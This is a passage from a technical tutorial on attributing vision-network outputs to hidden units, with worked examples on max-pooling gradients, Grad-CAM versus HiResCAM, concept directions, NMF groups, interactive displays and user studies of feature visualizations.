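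The choice of prompts matters at least as much. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest several prompts to compare with "The Colosseum is in" when studying how a model completes it with "Rome". "The Louvre is in" picks out the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, and an Italian version of the sentence picks out those that represent the language. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" picks out the parts that decide which fact to recall. A component that does the same thing on both prompts gets a score of zero. This is deliberate, because it lets researchers study one step at a time, but it also means that a list of the highest-scoring components doesn't include everything the model needs.

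Some researchers create the second input by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the key words, so they don't have to find a matching prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping the words for similar ones. When GPT-2 XL recalled a fact, the peak effect of restoring a group of layers was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped words. On some arithmetic tasks, however, swapping gave the sharper peaks. In GPT-2 small, noise made one attention head appear to hurt the model's performance, although earlier work had shown that the head helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms. They recommend swapping words but don't dismiss the results obtained with noise.

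These results are a good reason not to rely on a single reference input.

For image classifiers, a suitable second input is harder to find. Each unit belongs to a position, and the same position might contain an ear in one photograph and sky in an unrelated one. Using a copy of the original photograph with one object removed avoids this problem because everything else stays in place.

### Max pooling and chequered maps

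The remaining choice is whether to use the network's true gradient, which in GoogLeNet produces maps that are hard to read.

The cause is *max pooling*, which shrinks a layer's grid by keeping only the largest activation in each small window. If a two-by-two window contains activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the output is 4. A slight increase in the 4 raises the output by the same amount, while a slight increase in any of the others leaves it unchanged, so backpropagation sends the whole gradient to the largest activation. In the table, the target is assumed to rise by 1 for each rise of 1 in the pooled output. The table also includes the alternative used for the 2018 displays, which divides the gradient among the positions in proportion to their activations.

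| Activation | True gradient | Score | Shared gradient | Smoothed score | Fall in the target on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The true gradient assigns the whole score to one position, even if its neighbours' activations are almost as high. If the 3 were 4.1 instead, the whole score would move to that position. Across a map, this produces isolated bright spots whose exact positions mean very little.

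The spots also tend to form a regular pattern resembling a chequerboard. GoogLeNet's main pooling layers use windows three positions wide that move two positions at a time. Along a row, the first window covers positions 1 to 3 and the second covers positions 3 to 5, so position 3 belongs to two windows and position 4 to only one. In two dimensions, some positions belong to four windows and others to one. Positions in more windows have more chances to receive gradient, which produces the pattern. *Towards Better Understanding* (2022) reports a similar pattern in another classifier, VGG11, and attributes it to the pooling after the final convolutional layer.

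Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency strikes back*, tested whether max pooling causes the noise in the gradient. They measured how much of the gradient consisted of rapid changes between neighbouring positions, and found that this share rose sharply at each max-pooling layer of a ResNet50. The same happened in an untrained network, so the pattern doesn't come from training. Replacing max pooling with average pooling, which shares the gradient equally within each window, greatly reduced the noise. These tests are strong evidence that max pooling is the main source of the noise in such networks.

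### What smoothing changes

A footnote in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes two corrections to the gradient. One shares the gradient among a pooling window's inputs in proportion to their activations, and the other cancels the remaining chequerboard pattern. The second is probably necessary because some positions belong to more windows than others, which sharing within each window doesn't correct. The article applies these corrections only to maps of spatial positions. The code for its groups of units uses the true gradient by default, as does the code for the 2019 atlases.

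The smoothed scores in the table add up to 3, although the pooling layer's output is 4. They would be correct for a layer that averages its inputs with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, because that layer's output would be 3. The real network has no such layer, so the smoothed scores no longer estimate how the network responds to a small change.

The smoothed scores are sometimes better at predicting what happens if we remove a unit. Removing the 4 lowers the output by only 1, because the output becomes 3, so the smoothed score of 1.6 is closer to the true effect than the ordinary score of 4. For the other three positions, the ordinary score of zero is correct and the smoothed scores are too high. The smoothed scores are a reasonable summary of which area of the image supplied the evidence, but the true gradient, followed by an ablation check, is better for finding out what a particular unit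 did.

One implementation shares out the gradient only roughly in proportion to activation. It appears in *How can I more efficiently reduce noise in the gradient*, a post on the forum of the machine-learning library PyTorch, and is adapted from older TensorFlow code. For the backward pass, it replaces the maximum with the average of the squared activations divided by the average of their absolute values, with a small constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. For activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1, this again gives about 3. But the denominator also changes when an activation changes, so differentiating the formula gives shares of about 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1. The scores are then 2.0, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.1. They still add up to 3, but the weakest activation has a negative score, even though raising it could never lower the maximum. Small negative patches in a map made this way may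 therefore come from the formula rather than the network.

Muzellec and colleagues instead filtered the rapid changes out of the finished gradient. When they used the filtered gradient to predict how the output would respond to changes in the input image, the predictions were almost as accurate as those from the original gradient, which suggests that the filter removes little of importance. The filter also consistently improved the gradient methods' results on a standard test that deletes and inserts pixels in order of their scores. Some improvement was to be expected, because they had chosen the filter's strength to maximise performance on that test. Their results are for pixels and don't show that a filtered gradient is accurate for a single hidden unit, whose score the filter mixes with those of its neighbours.

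### Noise from strided convolutions

Many later networks shrink their grids with *strided convolutions*, which apply a detector at every second position. These have no winner-takes-all rule, but they also produce chequered gradients. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a two-by-two detector with three weights of 1 and one of −1. The detector moves two positions at a time, so each value in the layer below is multiplied by only one of the four weights. A quarter of the positions therefore receive a gradient of −1 and the rest receive 1, whatever the image contains.

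Herdt and colleagues wanted to see which cell nuclei a network relied on when it looked for tumours in tissue samples, and the pattern dominated their maps of hidden layers. They tried three remedies:

- They changed only the backward pass, averaging four copies of the gradient, each shifted by zero or one position in each direction.
- They changed the forward pass to match, running each strided convolution on four shifted copies of its input and averaging the results.
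- They trained a replacement for each strided convolution, made of two ordinary convolutions with a smooth shrinking step between them, to reproduce the original layer's output.

Changing only the backward pass leaves the predictions intact, but it raises the same worry as the 2018 correction, because the gradient no longer belongs to the network that made the prediction. Changing the forward pass as well shows how much the smoothed network differs from the original. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 73.3% to 53.3% for a ResNet34, but only from 76.2% to 73.0% for a ResNet50. For the ResNet34 at least, the smoothed gradient describes a network that behaves very differently from the original.

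The trained replacements did much better. The ResNet34 kept an accuracy of 73.1%, and its probability for the correct class differed from the original by 0.024 on average, compared with 0.30 when Herdt and colleagues changed the forward pass. They measured noise by adjusting each map for its overall scale and then adding up the differences between neighbouring positions. The trained replacements reduced this total by an average of 31.5% for gradient maps and 21.6% for DeepLIFT maps.

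A smoother map isn't necessarily more accurate, and these tests didn't involve removing units to check whether the scores predicted the effect. But the trained replacements have a clear advantage over editing the gradient by hand, because their scores use the exact gradient of a network that makes its own predictions. One can measure how closely those predictions match the original network's before trusting the map.

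## Scoring positions, channels and combinations of units

After we choose the target, the reference value and the gradient, a single photograph gives 103,488 scores in mixed4d. That is too many to read individually, so we have to combine them. The linear estimate makes this easy, though some natural ways of combining them count the same evidence twice.

Suppose we remove only part of a layer's activity, such as half of one unit's activation and all of another's. Write the part we remove as p₁, …, pₙ, one number for each unit. The first-order approximation predicts that the target falls by

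p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + … + pₙgₙ,

which is the *dot product* of the removed part with the gradient. If the part consists of a fraction aᵢ of each activation hᵢ, this equals a₁(h₁g₁) + … + aₙ(hₙgₙ), the same combination of the units' own scores. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives both versions of the rule in the footnote that contains the formula for a single unit.

### Adding up by position and by channel

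The simplest ways to combine units in the activation cube are by position and by channel. A *position score* adds the scores of all channels at one position, and a *channel score* adds the scores of one channel at all positions. For mixed4d, this gives 196 position scores or 528 channel scores. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.linear_approx*, part of a library of explanation methods, multiplies activations by gradients and sums over channels in one line of code.

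In this invented example, a layer with two channels and three positions processes a photograph of a dog and a cat. Each cell shows activation × gradient, with the Labrador logit as the target.

| Position | Ear channel | Fur channel | Position score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's left ear | 4 × 1 = 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 8 |
| Dog's right ear | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 |
| Cat's back | 0 × 0 = 0 | 3 × (−1) = −3 | −3 |
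| Channel score | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The fur channel contributes 5 on the dog and −3 on the cat, so it scores only 2 and looks unimportant. If the cat's fur had contributed −5 to "Labrador", the channel would have scored zero and dropped out of any list of important channels. Position scores can hide evidence in the same way when two channels at one position have contributions of opposite sign.

A simple remedy is to separate the positive and negative scores before summing each group, as Melander and colleagues did in ResNet-50. Their main text describes this order, but a formula in their supplement splits the channel totals instead, which would give 2 and 0 for the fur channel. They suggest that the two totals are similar in size in early layers because neighbouring parts of an image tend to look alike. To remove this repetition, a channel for edges or textures may have to contribute positively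 to the output in one place and negatively in another, much as some cells in the retina respond in opposite ways to the centre and surround of a spot.

Even position scores and channel scores together don't determine the scores of the units. Suppose there are two channels and two positions, each with a score of 4. The first channel's score may come entirely from the first position and the second channel's from the second, or the other way round. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls both position and channel scores extremely lossy for this reason. A floppy-ear detector's support for "Labrador retriever" is more interesting if you also know where the detector fired.

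### Grad-CAM averages the gradient first

The best-known heatmap of this kind, *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), uses a slightly different formula. It averages each channel's gradient over all positions to get one weight per channel, multiplies each channel's activations by its weight, adds up the channels at every position, and replaces negative results with zero. The last step is meant to keep only evidence for the class, and the maps located objects less well without it.

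In the table above, the ear channel's average gradient is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3, and the fur channel's is (2 + 1 − 1)/3, also 2/3. The Grad-CAM values for the three positions are therefore 4, 2 and 2, which also add up to 8, but only by coincidence. The cat's back gets as much credit as the dog's right ear, although the fur there lowers the logit, because averaging has replaced its gradient of −1 with 2/3.

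In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) object to this step. Their alternative, HiResCAM, is the position score. They prove that if only one fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, the HiResCAM map at that convolutional layer shows exactly how much each position adds to the logit. This is the linear case from earlier, in which every unit's score is its exact contribution.

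They also measured how far each map was from the locations that two such networks used, across 20 kinds of object. HiResCAM's distance was always 0, while Grad-CAM's ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. The zeros follow from the proof, so they aren't independent evidence, but Grad-CAM's distances show that averaging makes a difference in trained networks. In two examples from chest scans, Grad-CAM made it seem that a network had used the heart and the body wall to detect lung abnormalities, whereas the position scores pointed to the lungs.

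Grad-CAM's maps can nevertheless look better. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers pairs of maps for 250 combinations of image and class. For most classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object. In one of the two networks, Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped a little more with the outlines of the objects (31.8% against 29.1%). Draelos and Carin argue that overlap with the object is the wrong test, because a network might recognise a train by its tracks, in which case a correct explanation would highlight the tracks. This seems right for maps meant to explain the network, but not for maps meant to locate the object.

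The two methods agree at the last convolutional layer of GoogLeNet, apart from scale and the missing negative values. The network averages each channel over all positions after that layer, so each channel's gradient is the same at every position and averaging it changes nothing. The methods can differ at mixed4d. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes its own score as similar to Grad-CAM without the averaging, and smooths the max-pooling gradient instead. Averaging over positions also suppresses the chequered noise from max pooling, but it removes real differences between positions too.

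### Directions that overlap

A network may represent something, such as stripes, with a *direction*, which is a weighted combination of many units. Scoring directions takes more care than scoring channels because two directions can involve the same units.

Take a layer with two units, activations h = (3, 1) and gradient (1, 2). The units score 3 and 2, for a total of 5. Now suppose we think the network represents one thing by the direction (1, 0) and another by (1, 1). We can write the activations as

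(3, 1) = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1).

The slope of the target along (1, 0) is 1, and along (1, 1) it is 1 + 2 = 3. The scores of the two parts are therefore 2 × 1 = 2 and 1 × 3 = 3, which again add up to 5. The total is the same however h is split into parts, because if h is a sum of parts cⱼvⱼ, the scores cⱼ(vⱼ · g) add up to (c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …) · g = h · g.

However, a direction's share depends on the other directions in the set, so it is meaningful only when they are specified. The direction (1, 0) scores 3 when paired with (0, 1), but only 2 when paired with (1, 1), because (1, 1) then accounts for some of the first unit's activation.

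A common shortcut is to project the activations onto each direction separately, which means finding the multiple of that direction that is closest to h. The multiple is 3 for (1, 0) and 2 for (1, 1), so the scores are 3 × 1 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. These total 9, but the layer's scores add up to 5, because both projections count the first unit's activation.

Projection gives correct scores when the directions are perpendicular. With (1, 1) and (1, −1), the multiples are 2 and 1 and the scores are 6 and −1, which add up to 5. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) proves this for any complete set of perpendicular directions or groups of directions, using activation times gradient or several other attribution methods. The score of 6 for (1, 1) is therefore correct when the other direction is (1, −1), but not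 when it is (1, 0).

The rule is therefore to decompose the activations first, then score the parts and report the remainder. If we had proposed only the direction (1, 1), the closest fit would be (2, 2), which scores 6, and the remainder would be (1, −1), which scores −1. Leaving out the remainder would attribute 6 to one direction when the whole layer scores 5.

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) is a good example of reporting the residual, the part of a score that the attribution leaves unexplained. It breaks down a scene classifier's logit of 19.7 into the contributions of learned concepts, with a residual of 0.28. Individual contributions can still be unreliable when the residual is small. In some cases the directions were imperfectly learned, and correcting for this reversed the sign of a concept's contribution.

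The same dot product scores the features of a sparse autoencoder, which approximates a model's activations as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature fires. A feature's score is that strength, or its difference between two prompts, times the slope of the target along the feature's direction. Zhang and colleagues describe how researchers use such scores to find the features relevant to a behaviour and the connections between them. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) also scores the autoencoder's error, so the result includes the part of the activations that the features don't capture.

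### The slope along a concept

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes its channel scores as similar to work done around the same time by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Their method, TCAV, lets the user choose the concept. To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", you collect pictures of striped things and some random pictures, and train a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, scaled to length 1, represents "striped". TCAV calculates the slope of the zebra logit along that direction for each picture of a zebra, and reports the fraction of pictures with a positive slope.

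TCAV uses the gradient but not the activation. In the two-unit example, the slope along (1, 1) is 3, or about 2.1 after scaling, and it would be the same if both units were inactive and the gradient hadn't changed. An image of a zebra hidden behind a wall could therefore count in favour of stripes. The hidden snout in the earlier example is the same kind of case. TCAV estimates whether more stripes would raise the logit, whereas an attribution score estimates how much the stripes in this picture raised it.

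Even a random set of pictures produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and reject a concept whose fraction doesn't differ significantly from one half. Counting only signs can also make the result vary a lot between runs, as *α-TCAV* (2026) points out. A slope barely above zero counts fully and one barely below counts for nothing, so a small change in the direction can change the sign for many pictures at once.

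A more basic problem is that the direction that best separates two sets of activations may not be the direction in which the concept moves them. Suppose stripes raise only the first unit, while changes in lighting shift both units equally. Subtracting the second unit from the first cancels the lighting and best detects stripes, so the classifier finds (1, −1). If the target's gradient is (1, 2), its slope along (1, −1) is negative, although adding stripes would raise the target. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports that directions taken from classifier weights can give arbitrary TCAV scores for this kind of reason, in a toy setting and on artificial images of birds.

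Kim and colleagues also note that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have directions that are far from perpendicular. This would matter if someone projected activations onto those directions and added up the scores, but it is not a problem for TCAV, which is not meant to divide up the output.

### Groups from matrix factorization

TCAV needs someone to choose the concepts in advance. The 2018 displays instead used *non-negative matrix factorization* (NMF) to find groups of units automatically. The method first flattens the cube into a matrix with one row per position and one column per channel (196 by 528 for mixed4d). NMF then approximates this matrix as a sum of a few groups. Each group has a map of its strength at each position and a weight for each channel, and none of these numbers may be negative.

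The dog and cat example has three rows of activations: (4, 2), (2, 1) and (0, 3). Two groups reproduce them exactly:

- The first has the recipe (2, 1), two parts ear to one part fur, and is present at the three positions with strengths 2, 1 and 0.
- The second has the recipe (0, 1), fur alone, with strengths 0, 0 and 3.

The activity scores sum to 11 in the first group and −3 in the second. The factorization has separated the dog's fur from the cat's, which the channel score of 2 combined. But NMF didn't use the gradients here, so if the fur on one of the dog's ears had counted against "Labrador", positive and negative scores would have cancelled within the first group.

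These groups apply to one photograph, and another photograph needs new ones. Olah and colleagues accept that ruling out negative numbers makes the approximation less efficient, but they found the resulting groups more independent and more meaningful. (The same factorization later served to explain an agent trained to play a video game, which a later section covers.)

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) compared NMF with two other ways of grouping, k-means and principal component analysis (PCA). It looked for groups shared by all images of a class, so its results may not carry over exactly to groups for one image. K-means assigns each set of activations to a single cluster. PCA uses perpendicular directions and allows negative amounts, so it can reconstruct negative activations that a ReLU could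 never produce. The table gives results for ResNet-50, and lower is better in both columns.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Change in the groups between subsets of images |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.14 |

NMF reconstructs the activations almost as well as PCA, and its groups are much more stable. But all three errors are large, which is a strong reason to also score the remainder that the groups leave out. The target may be insensitive to that remainder, but we can't know without checking.

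Fel and colleagues strictly separate the search for groups from the scoring. A "grass" group may be essential for describing the activations on a photograph of a St Bernard but hardly matter for the classification. They prove that in the penultimate layer, where the logit is a weighted sum, activation times gradient ranks the groups in the best possible order for a test that deletes them one by one. The proof doesn't extend to earlier layers, and the importance estimates they measured on ResNet-50 generally became less faithful further from the output.

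### Factoring activations, gradients or scores

NMF finds the groups that best reproduce the matrix it is given, so the choice of matrix determines what the groups are useful for. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* considers factoring the activations (what the network detected), the gradients (what would change the output) or the scores (what caused the output). Its displays use groups found by factoring activations. The other two matrices contain negative numbers, so NMF needs some adjustment to handle them, such as treating the positive and negative parts separately.

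The shares can differ greatly between these options even when the directions are the same. In the two-unit example, we can decompose the gradient instead of the activations: (1, 2) = 2 × (1, 1) − 1 × (1, 0). The dot products of h with the two directions are 4 and 3, so (1, 1) scores 8 and (1, 0) scores −3. Decomposing the activations gave 3 and 2, which also add up to 5. Interpretable Basis Decomposition, a 2018 method by Zhou, Sun and Bau, decomposes the gradient. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) explains that the method writes each class's final-layer weights as a combination of concept directions. Those weights are the gradient of the class's logit.

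Chormai and colleagues tested whether taking the output into account when searching for directions affects the quality of the explanation. PCA without centring picks the direction that captures the most of the activations. Their variant, PRCA, picks the direction with the highest average score for a class. For each class, they took 10,000 sets of activations from 500 training images, found one direction with each method, and made a heatmap of the evidence that passed through that direction alone. They then deleted patches of the image in the order given by the heatmap and recorded how fast the class score fell. A lower result means that the score fell faster and the explanation was better.

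In VGG-16, PRCA's direction scored 5.36, PCA's 7.92 and a random direction 9.28, where lower is better. In a newer network, NFNet-F0, PRCA's direction scored 3.84, while PCA's did worse than a random one (6.64 against 5.46). The strongest pattern in the activations can evidently be one the network barely uses for the class. In a ResNet18 the two methods scored almost the same, perhaps because the tested layer lies just before the output. These heatmaps used layer-wise relevance propagation instead of activation times gradient, so the figures support the general point more than any particular formula.

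Groups that describe a single layer well may have little to do with the groups in the next. To follow evidence through the network, Olah and colleagues wanted the groups of an earlier layer to build up naturally into those of a later one. Their scheme works backwards:

1. Factor the later layer into N groups.
2. Score every unit in the earlier layer with each of those groups, in turn, as the target.
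3. Split each unit's activation into N entries, in proportion to the absolute values of its N scores.
4. Factor the enlarged matrix, which has N columns for each channel.
5. Merge the N copies of each channel in the resulting recipes.

Suppose a unit has an activation of 6 and scores of 2 and −1 for two later groups. Step 3 splits the 6 into 4 for the first group and 2 for the second. If the same channel mostly supports the second group at another position, its activation there goes mainly into the second group's column, and the factorization tends to put the two positions into different groups. One weakness is that the split uses absolute values, so it ties a unit to a later group whether the unit supports or suppresses that group. Olah and colleagues were not confident in the scheme and expected a better one to replace it.

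### Decomposing contributions across many images

Melander and colleagues apply the third option, factoring the scores, on a much larger scale. They use their method, CODEC, to look for patterns in hidden-unit contributions across all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For each image, the target is the highest logit.

This version of integrated gradients moves from a reference image to the real one in ten steps. At each step, it multiplies the change in a unit's activation by the current gradient, then adds up the ten products. If the gradient stayed constant throughout, the result would be the gradient times the unit's activation, with the activation measured relative to its value on the reference image.

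One reason to average the gradients is that the contributions of a whole layer then add up to the change in the output, apart from the error of using only ten steps. In the earlier example, y = 2h₁ + ReLU(h₂ + h₃ − 3) with activations 2, 1 and 3, the plain scores of 4, 1 and 3 add up to 8, although y is 5. If all three activations rise together from zero, the ReLU is active only for the last quarter of the path, so the average gradients are 2, 0.25 and 0.25. The contributions are then 4, 0.25 and 0.75, which add up to 5. Averaging also avoids giving a unit a score of zero merely because the gradient vanishes at the end of the path. On ResNet-50, it takes 293 milliseconds per image, about three times as long as the 93 milliseconds for a version of activation times gradient.

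Next, they add up each channel's contributions over all positions, keep the positive part, and train a sparse autoencoder to reproduce the results from a small number of "modes", which are sets of channels that tend to contribute together. Unlike the NMF groups of 2018, modes apply to every image, but they contain no information about position. The autoencoder accounted for 85% of the variance in contributions, averaged over layers, and a similar one trained on activations accounted for 84%, so the two fitted their data about equally well.

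At every layer, fewer channels dominated the contributions than dominated the activations, which means that many active channels contributed little to the network's top answer. Contribution modes also matched individual ImageNet classes more closely than activation modes did, especially in the middle of the network. Melander and colleagues stress that the method never uses class labels, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because information about the class enters through the gradient of the target, which is the logit of the class the network chose.

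Their ablations are better evidence. For the class "black widow", they took the two best-matching modes and removed the 2% of channels that mattered most in them. Accuracy fell sharply on black widows but was largely unchanged on other classes. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise little except black widows. Across randomly sampled classes, contribution modes identified the necessary channels more reliably than activation modes, and fewer channels had to be removed to disable a class.

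The results for a vision transformer, a newer kind of image classifier, are weaker. In two of the three kinds of layer tested, activation modes matched the classes better than contribution modes did. Yet removing channels chosen from contribution modes harmed the intended class more selectively. In the deeper half of the network's main stream of activations, removing channels chosen from activation modes hurt other classes more than the intended one.

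## Building an interactive display from the scores

A list of channel scores identifies each channel by a number, so a reader might learn that channel 97 of mixed4d raised the Labrador logit by 0.4 without knowing what channel 97 detects. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* replaces the numbers with a *semantic dictionary*, which pairs every unit with an icon, the unit's feature visualization, and sorts the icons by how strongly the units fire. Each channel runs the same detector at every position, so 528 icons are enough for all 103,488 units in mixed4d. For a position on a dog's head, the top icons might resemble floppy ears, snouts and fur.

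Olah and colleagues prefer pictures to words because words lose detail. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to respond to ears of different lengths and droopiness in different surroundings. It may also detect things that have no common name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water.

A builder can sort the dictionary by activation or by score. Sorting by activation works for showing what the network detected, but it is a mistake for showing why the network predicted "Labrador retriever". In the invented network with ear, grass and snout detectors, this sort would put grass first.

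### The displays of 2018

One of the article's displays divides each layer into a grid by position. Each cell shows a picture of everything the network detected there. Cells are larger where the activity was stronger, although a large cell may have contributed nothing to the output. The software also scores each position on all 1,000 classes. Because that is too many numbers to read in every cell, it applies *dimensionality reduction*, which replaces each long list with a few numbers while keeping similar lists close together, and turns the result into a colour. Positions that support similar classes get similar colours. The colours only suggest where to look, and the user hovers over a position to see which classes it supports most.

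A second display ranks channels by their contribution to the classification and shows an icon for each. Hovering over an icon shows the classes the channel supports most and a heatmap of where it fired. Clicking the icon shows the channels in earlier layers that contributed most to that channel and the channels in later layers that it supports most.

Scores between two hidden layers use the usual formula, with a hidden activation as the target. In the invented network, the "dog head" unit computes ReLU(2 × ear + 3 × snout) and has an activation of 6. For this target, the ear detector scores 3 × 2 = 6 (its activation times its weight), and the snout detector scores 0. The "dog head" unit scores 6 × 2 = 12 on the Labrador logit. A user can therefore trace the logit back to the "dog head" unit, and that unit back to the ear detector.

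The last display summarises several layers at once. It reduces each layer to a few NMF groups and draws the connections between them as a Sankey diagram, a flow chart in which the width of a band represents an amount. A width can't be negative, so a builder has to use something else, such as a second colour, to show that one group suppresses another.

### A grammar of displays

Olah and colleagues describe such displays with a small grammar. The builder chooses which layers to include, how to divide them, what to show for each piece, and in what style. Operations such as filtering then change what appears.

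| Display | Pieces | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic dictionary | Single units | Activations | Sorted icons |
| Map of positions | Positions | Activations and scores on all classes | Pictures with size and colour |
| Channel ranking | Channels | Scores on classes and other channels | Icons, with heatmaps on hover |
| Flow diagram | NMF groups | Scores between groups | Icons joined by bands |

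The grammar is most useful for working out a display that answers a particular question. Suppose that the network's first choice for a photograph of a dog and a cat is "Labrador retriever" and its second is "tiger cat", and that we want to know why it preferred the first. The display at the top of the 2018 article addresses this kind of question with icons for the channels of mixed4d, a filter based on their scores for the chosen classes, and heatmaps on hover. We could adapt it as follows:

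1. Keep mixed4d, where many detectors respond to parts of objects, but cut it into six NMF groups so that the user can read all of them.
2. Show each group's icon with two bars, one for its score on each logit.
3. Sort the groups by the difference between the two scores.
4. When the user hovers over a group, show where in the photograph its score comes from.
5. Add a row for the part of the layer that the groups leave out and another for the biases in later layers, then print the actual difference between the logits underneath.

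The score used for sorting in step 3 affects the order of the groups. In a made-up example, one group scores 1.5 on "Labrador retriever" and 1.4 on "tiger cat", and another scores −1 and −2. Sorting by the Labrador score would put the first group well above the second, even though its Labrador score is only 0.1 higher than its cat score, compared with a difference of 1 for the second group.

### How a display can mislead

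Olah and colleagues expect a trustworthy interface to be one whose users don't draw false conclusions from the correct information it shows. By this standard, a display can be untrustworthy even if all its scores are correct.

Hiding negative scores is an easy way to simplify a display, but it would entirely remove the invented group with scores of −1 and −2, which contributed far more than the other group to the dog's lead over the cat.

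A list of the highest scores can also omit many small scores that add up to a large amount. Suppose ten of the 528 channels score 0.3 each and the other 518 score −0.005 each. The top ten total 3.0, but the rest subtract 2.59, leaving 0.41. Olah and colleagues estimate that it would take a person hours to go through the channels that slightly affect an output, so some filtering is unavoidable. A builder can at least add a row showing the positive and negative totals of the omitted channels.

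Some evidence suggests that short lists of single neurons leave out a lot. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, removed neurons from AlexNet in order of how much their activations varied between images, then did the same with principal components. In most layers, removing the top components reduced accuracy more than removing the top neurons. They ranked both by variance rather than by contribution to an output, so this is only indirect evidence about lists of scores.

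Summing scores over positions or channels can cancel evidence, and a heatmap shown on hover may not reveal it. The heatmaps in the 2018 channel display show activations, not scores. In the earlier example of a dog and a cat, the fur channel had activations of 2 and 1 on the dog's ears and 3 on the cat's back, with scores of 4, 1 and −3. An activation heatmap for this channel would be brightest on the cat's back, the one place where the channel counted against "Labrador". A heatmap of scores would show positive values on the ears and a negative value on the back.

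Displays built from groups also have to deal with the part of the logit that the groups don't explain. If a diagram shows six groups and omits this remainder, the groups look like the whole layer, and the user can't tell whether they explain most of the logit or only a small part.

If the software gives the highest position score in each image the brightest red, a photograph with a maximum score of 6 and one with a maximum of 0.06 produce maps that look equally strong. A fixed scale makes the maps comparable but leaves the second almost blank. Scaling each map separately and printing its maximum beside it is probably the best compromise. The colours that stand for classes also become hard to compare if the software repeats the dimensionality reduction for every photograph, because the same green can stand for dogs in one and vehicles in another.

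### Whether the icons help people

A misleading picture makes the explanation wrong even if the score is correct. If a channel's icon looks like an ear but the channel responds to something else, the user will conclude that ears raised the logit.

Olah and colleagues synthesised their icons because photographs contain misleading correlations. Photographs that activate an eye detector usually contain whole faces too, so they don't show whether the channel responds to eyes or to faces. The argument is reasonable, but experiments have given it little support.

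Borowski (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used the network from the 2018 displays. Participants saw images that strongly activate a channel and then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it. With synthetic images, they were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ordinary photographs, they were more accurate, faster and more confident.

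Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether synthetic images are better at isolating the cause of a channel's response, which the previous experiment didn't test. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a channel and covered part of each with a square patch, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. The study recruited 323 people online, and 50 of them in each of five groups answered 18 main questions. Four groups saw nine reference images for the channel, and the fifth saw none.

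| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic visualizations | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

The icons therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Always choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible would have scored 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better, so inattention doesn't explain the result. The patches had a fixed size and often couldn't cover exactly the part that mattered, which may have limited how well anyone could do.

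Newer visualization methods may produce better icons. *Sparks of Explainability* reports a study based on the covered-photograph design, with 174 participants and three networks, in which accuracy depended on both the visualization method and the network. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) made the image produce a distribution of activations similar to that of real photographs, instead of maximising the activation. They also gave less weight to activity that didn't contribute to the chosen unit, such as responses to grass behind an animal. In a study with 58 participants, people's own descriptions of pictures of whole classes were much closer to the correct class name than with earlier methods. This shows that the pictures are easier to recognise, but the study didn't test whether people can use them to predict a hidden unit's behaviour. For hidden units, participants only rated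 how closely the pictures matched photographs that activate the unit.

The usual test, choosing between two photographs, can also exaggerate how much people understand. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which contain almost no information about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could work out what the unit did not respond to. Results such as Borowski's 82% therefore look less impressive than a comparison with 50% chance suggests. This objection applies less to the covered-photograph study, because it measured how well people did without references.

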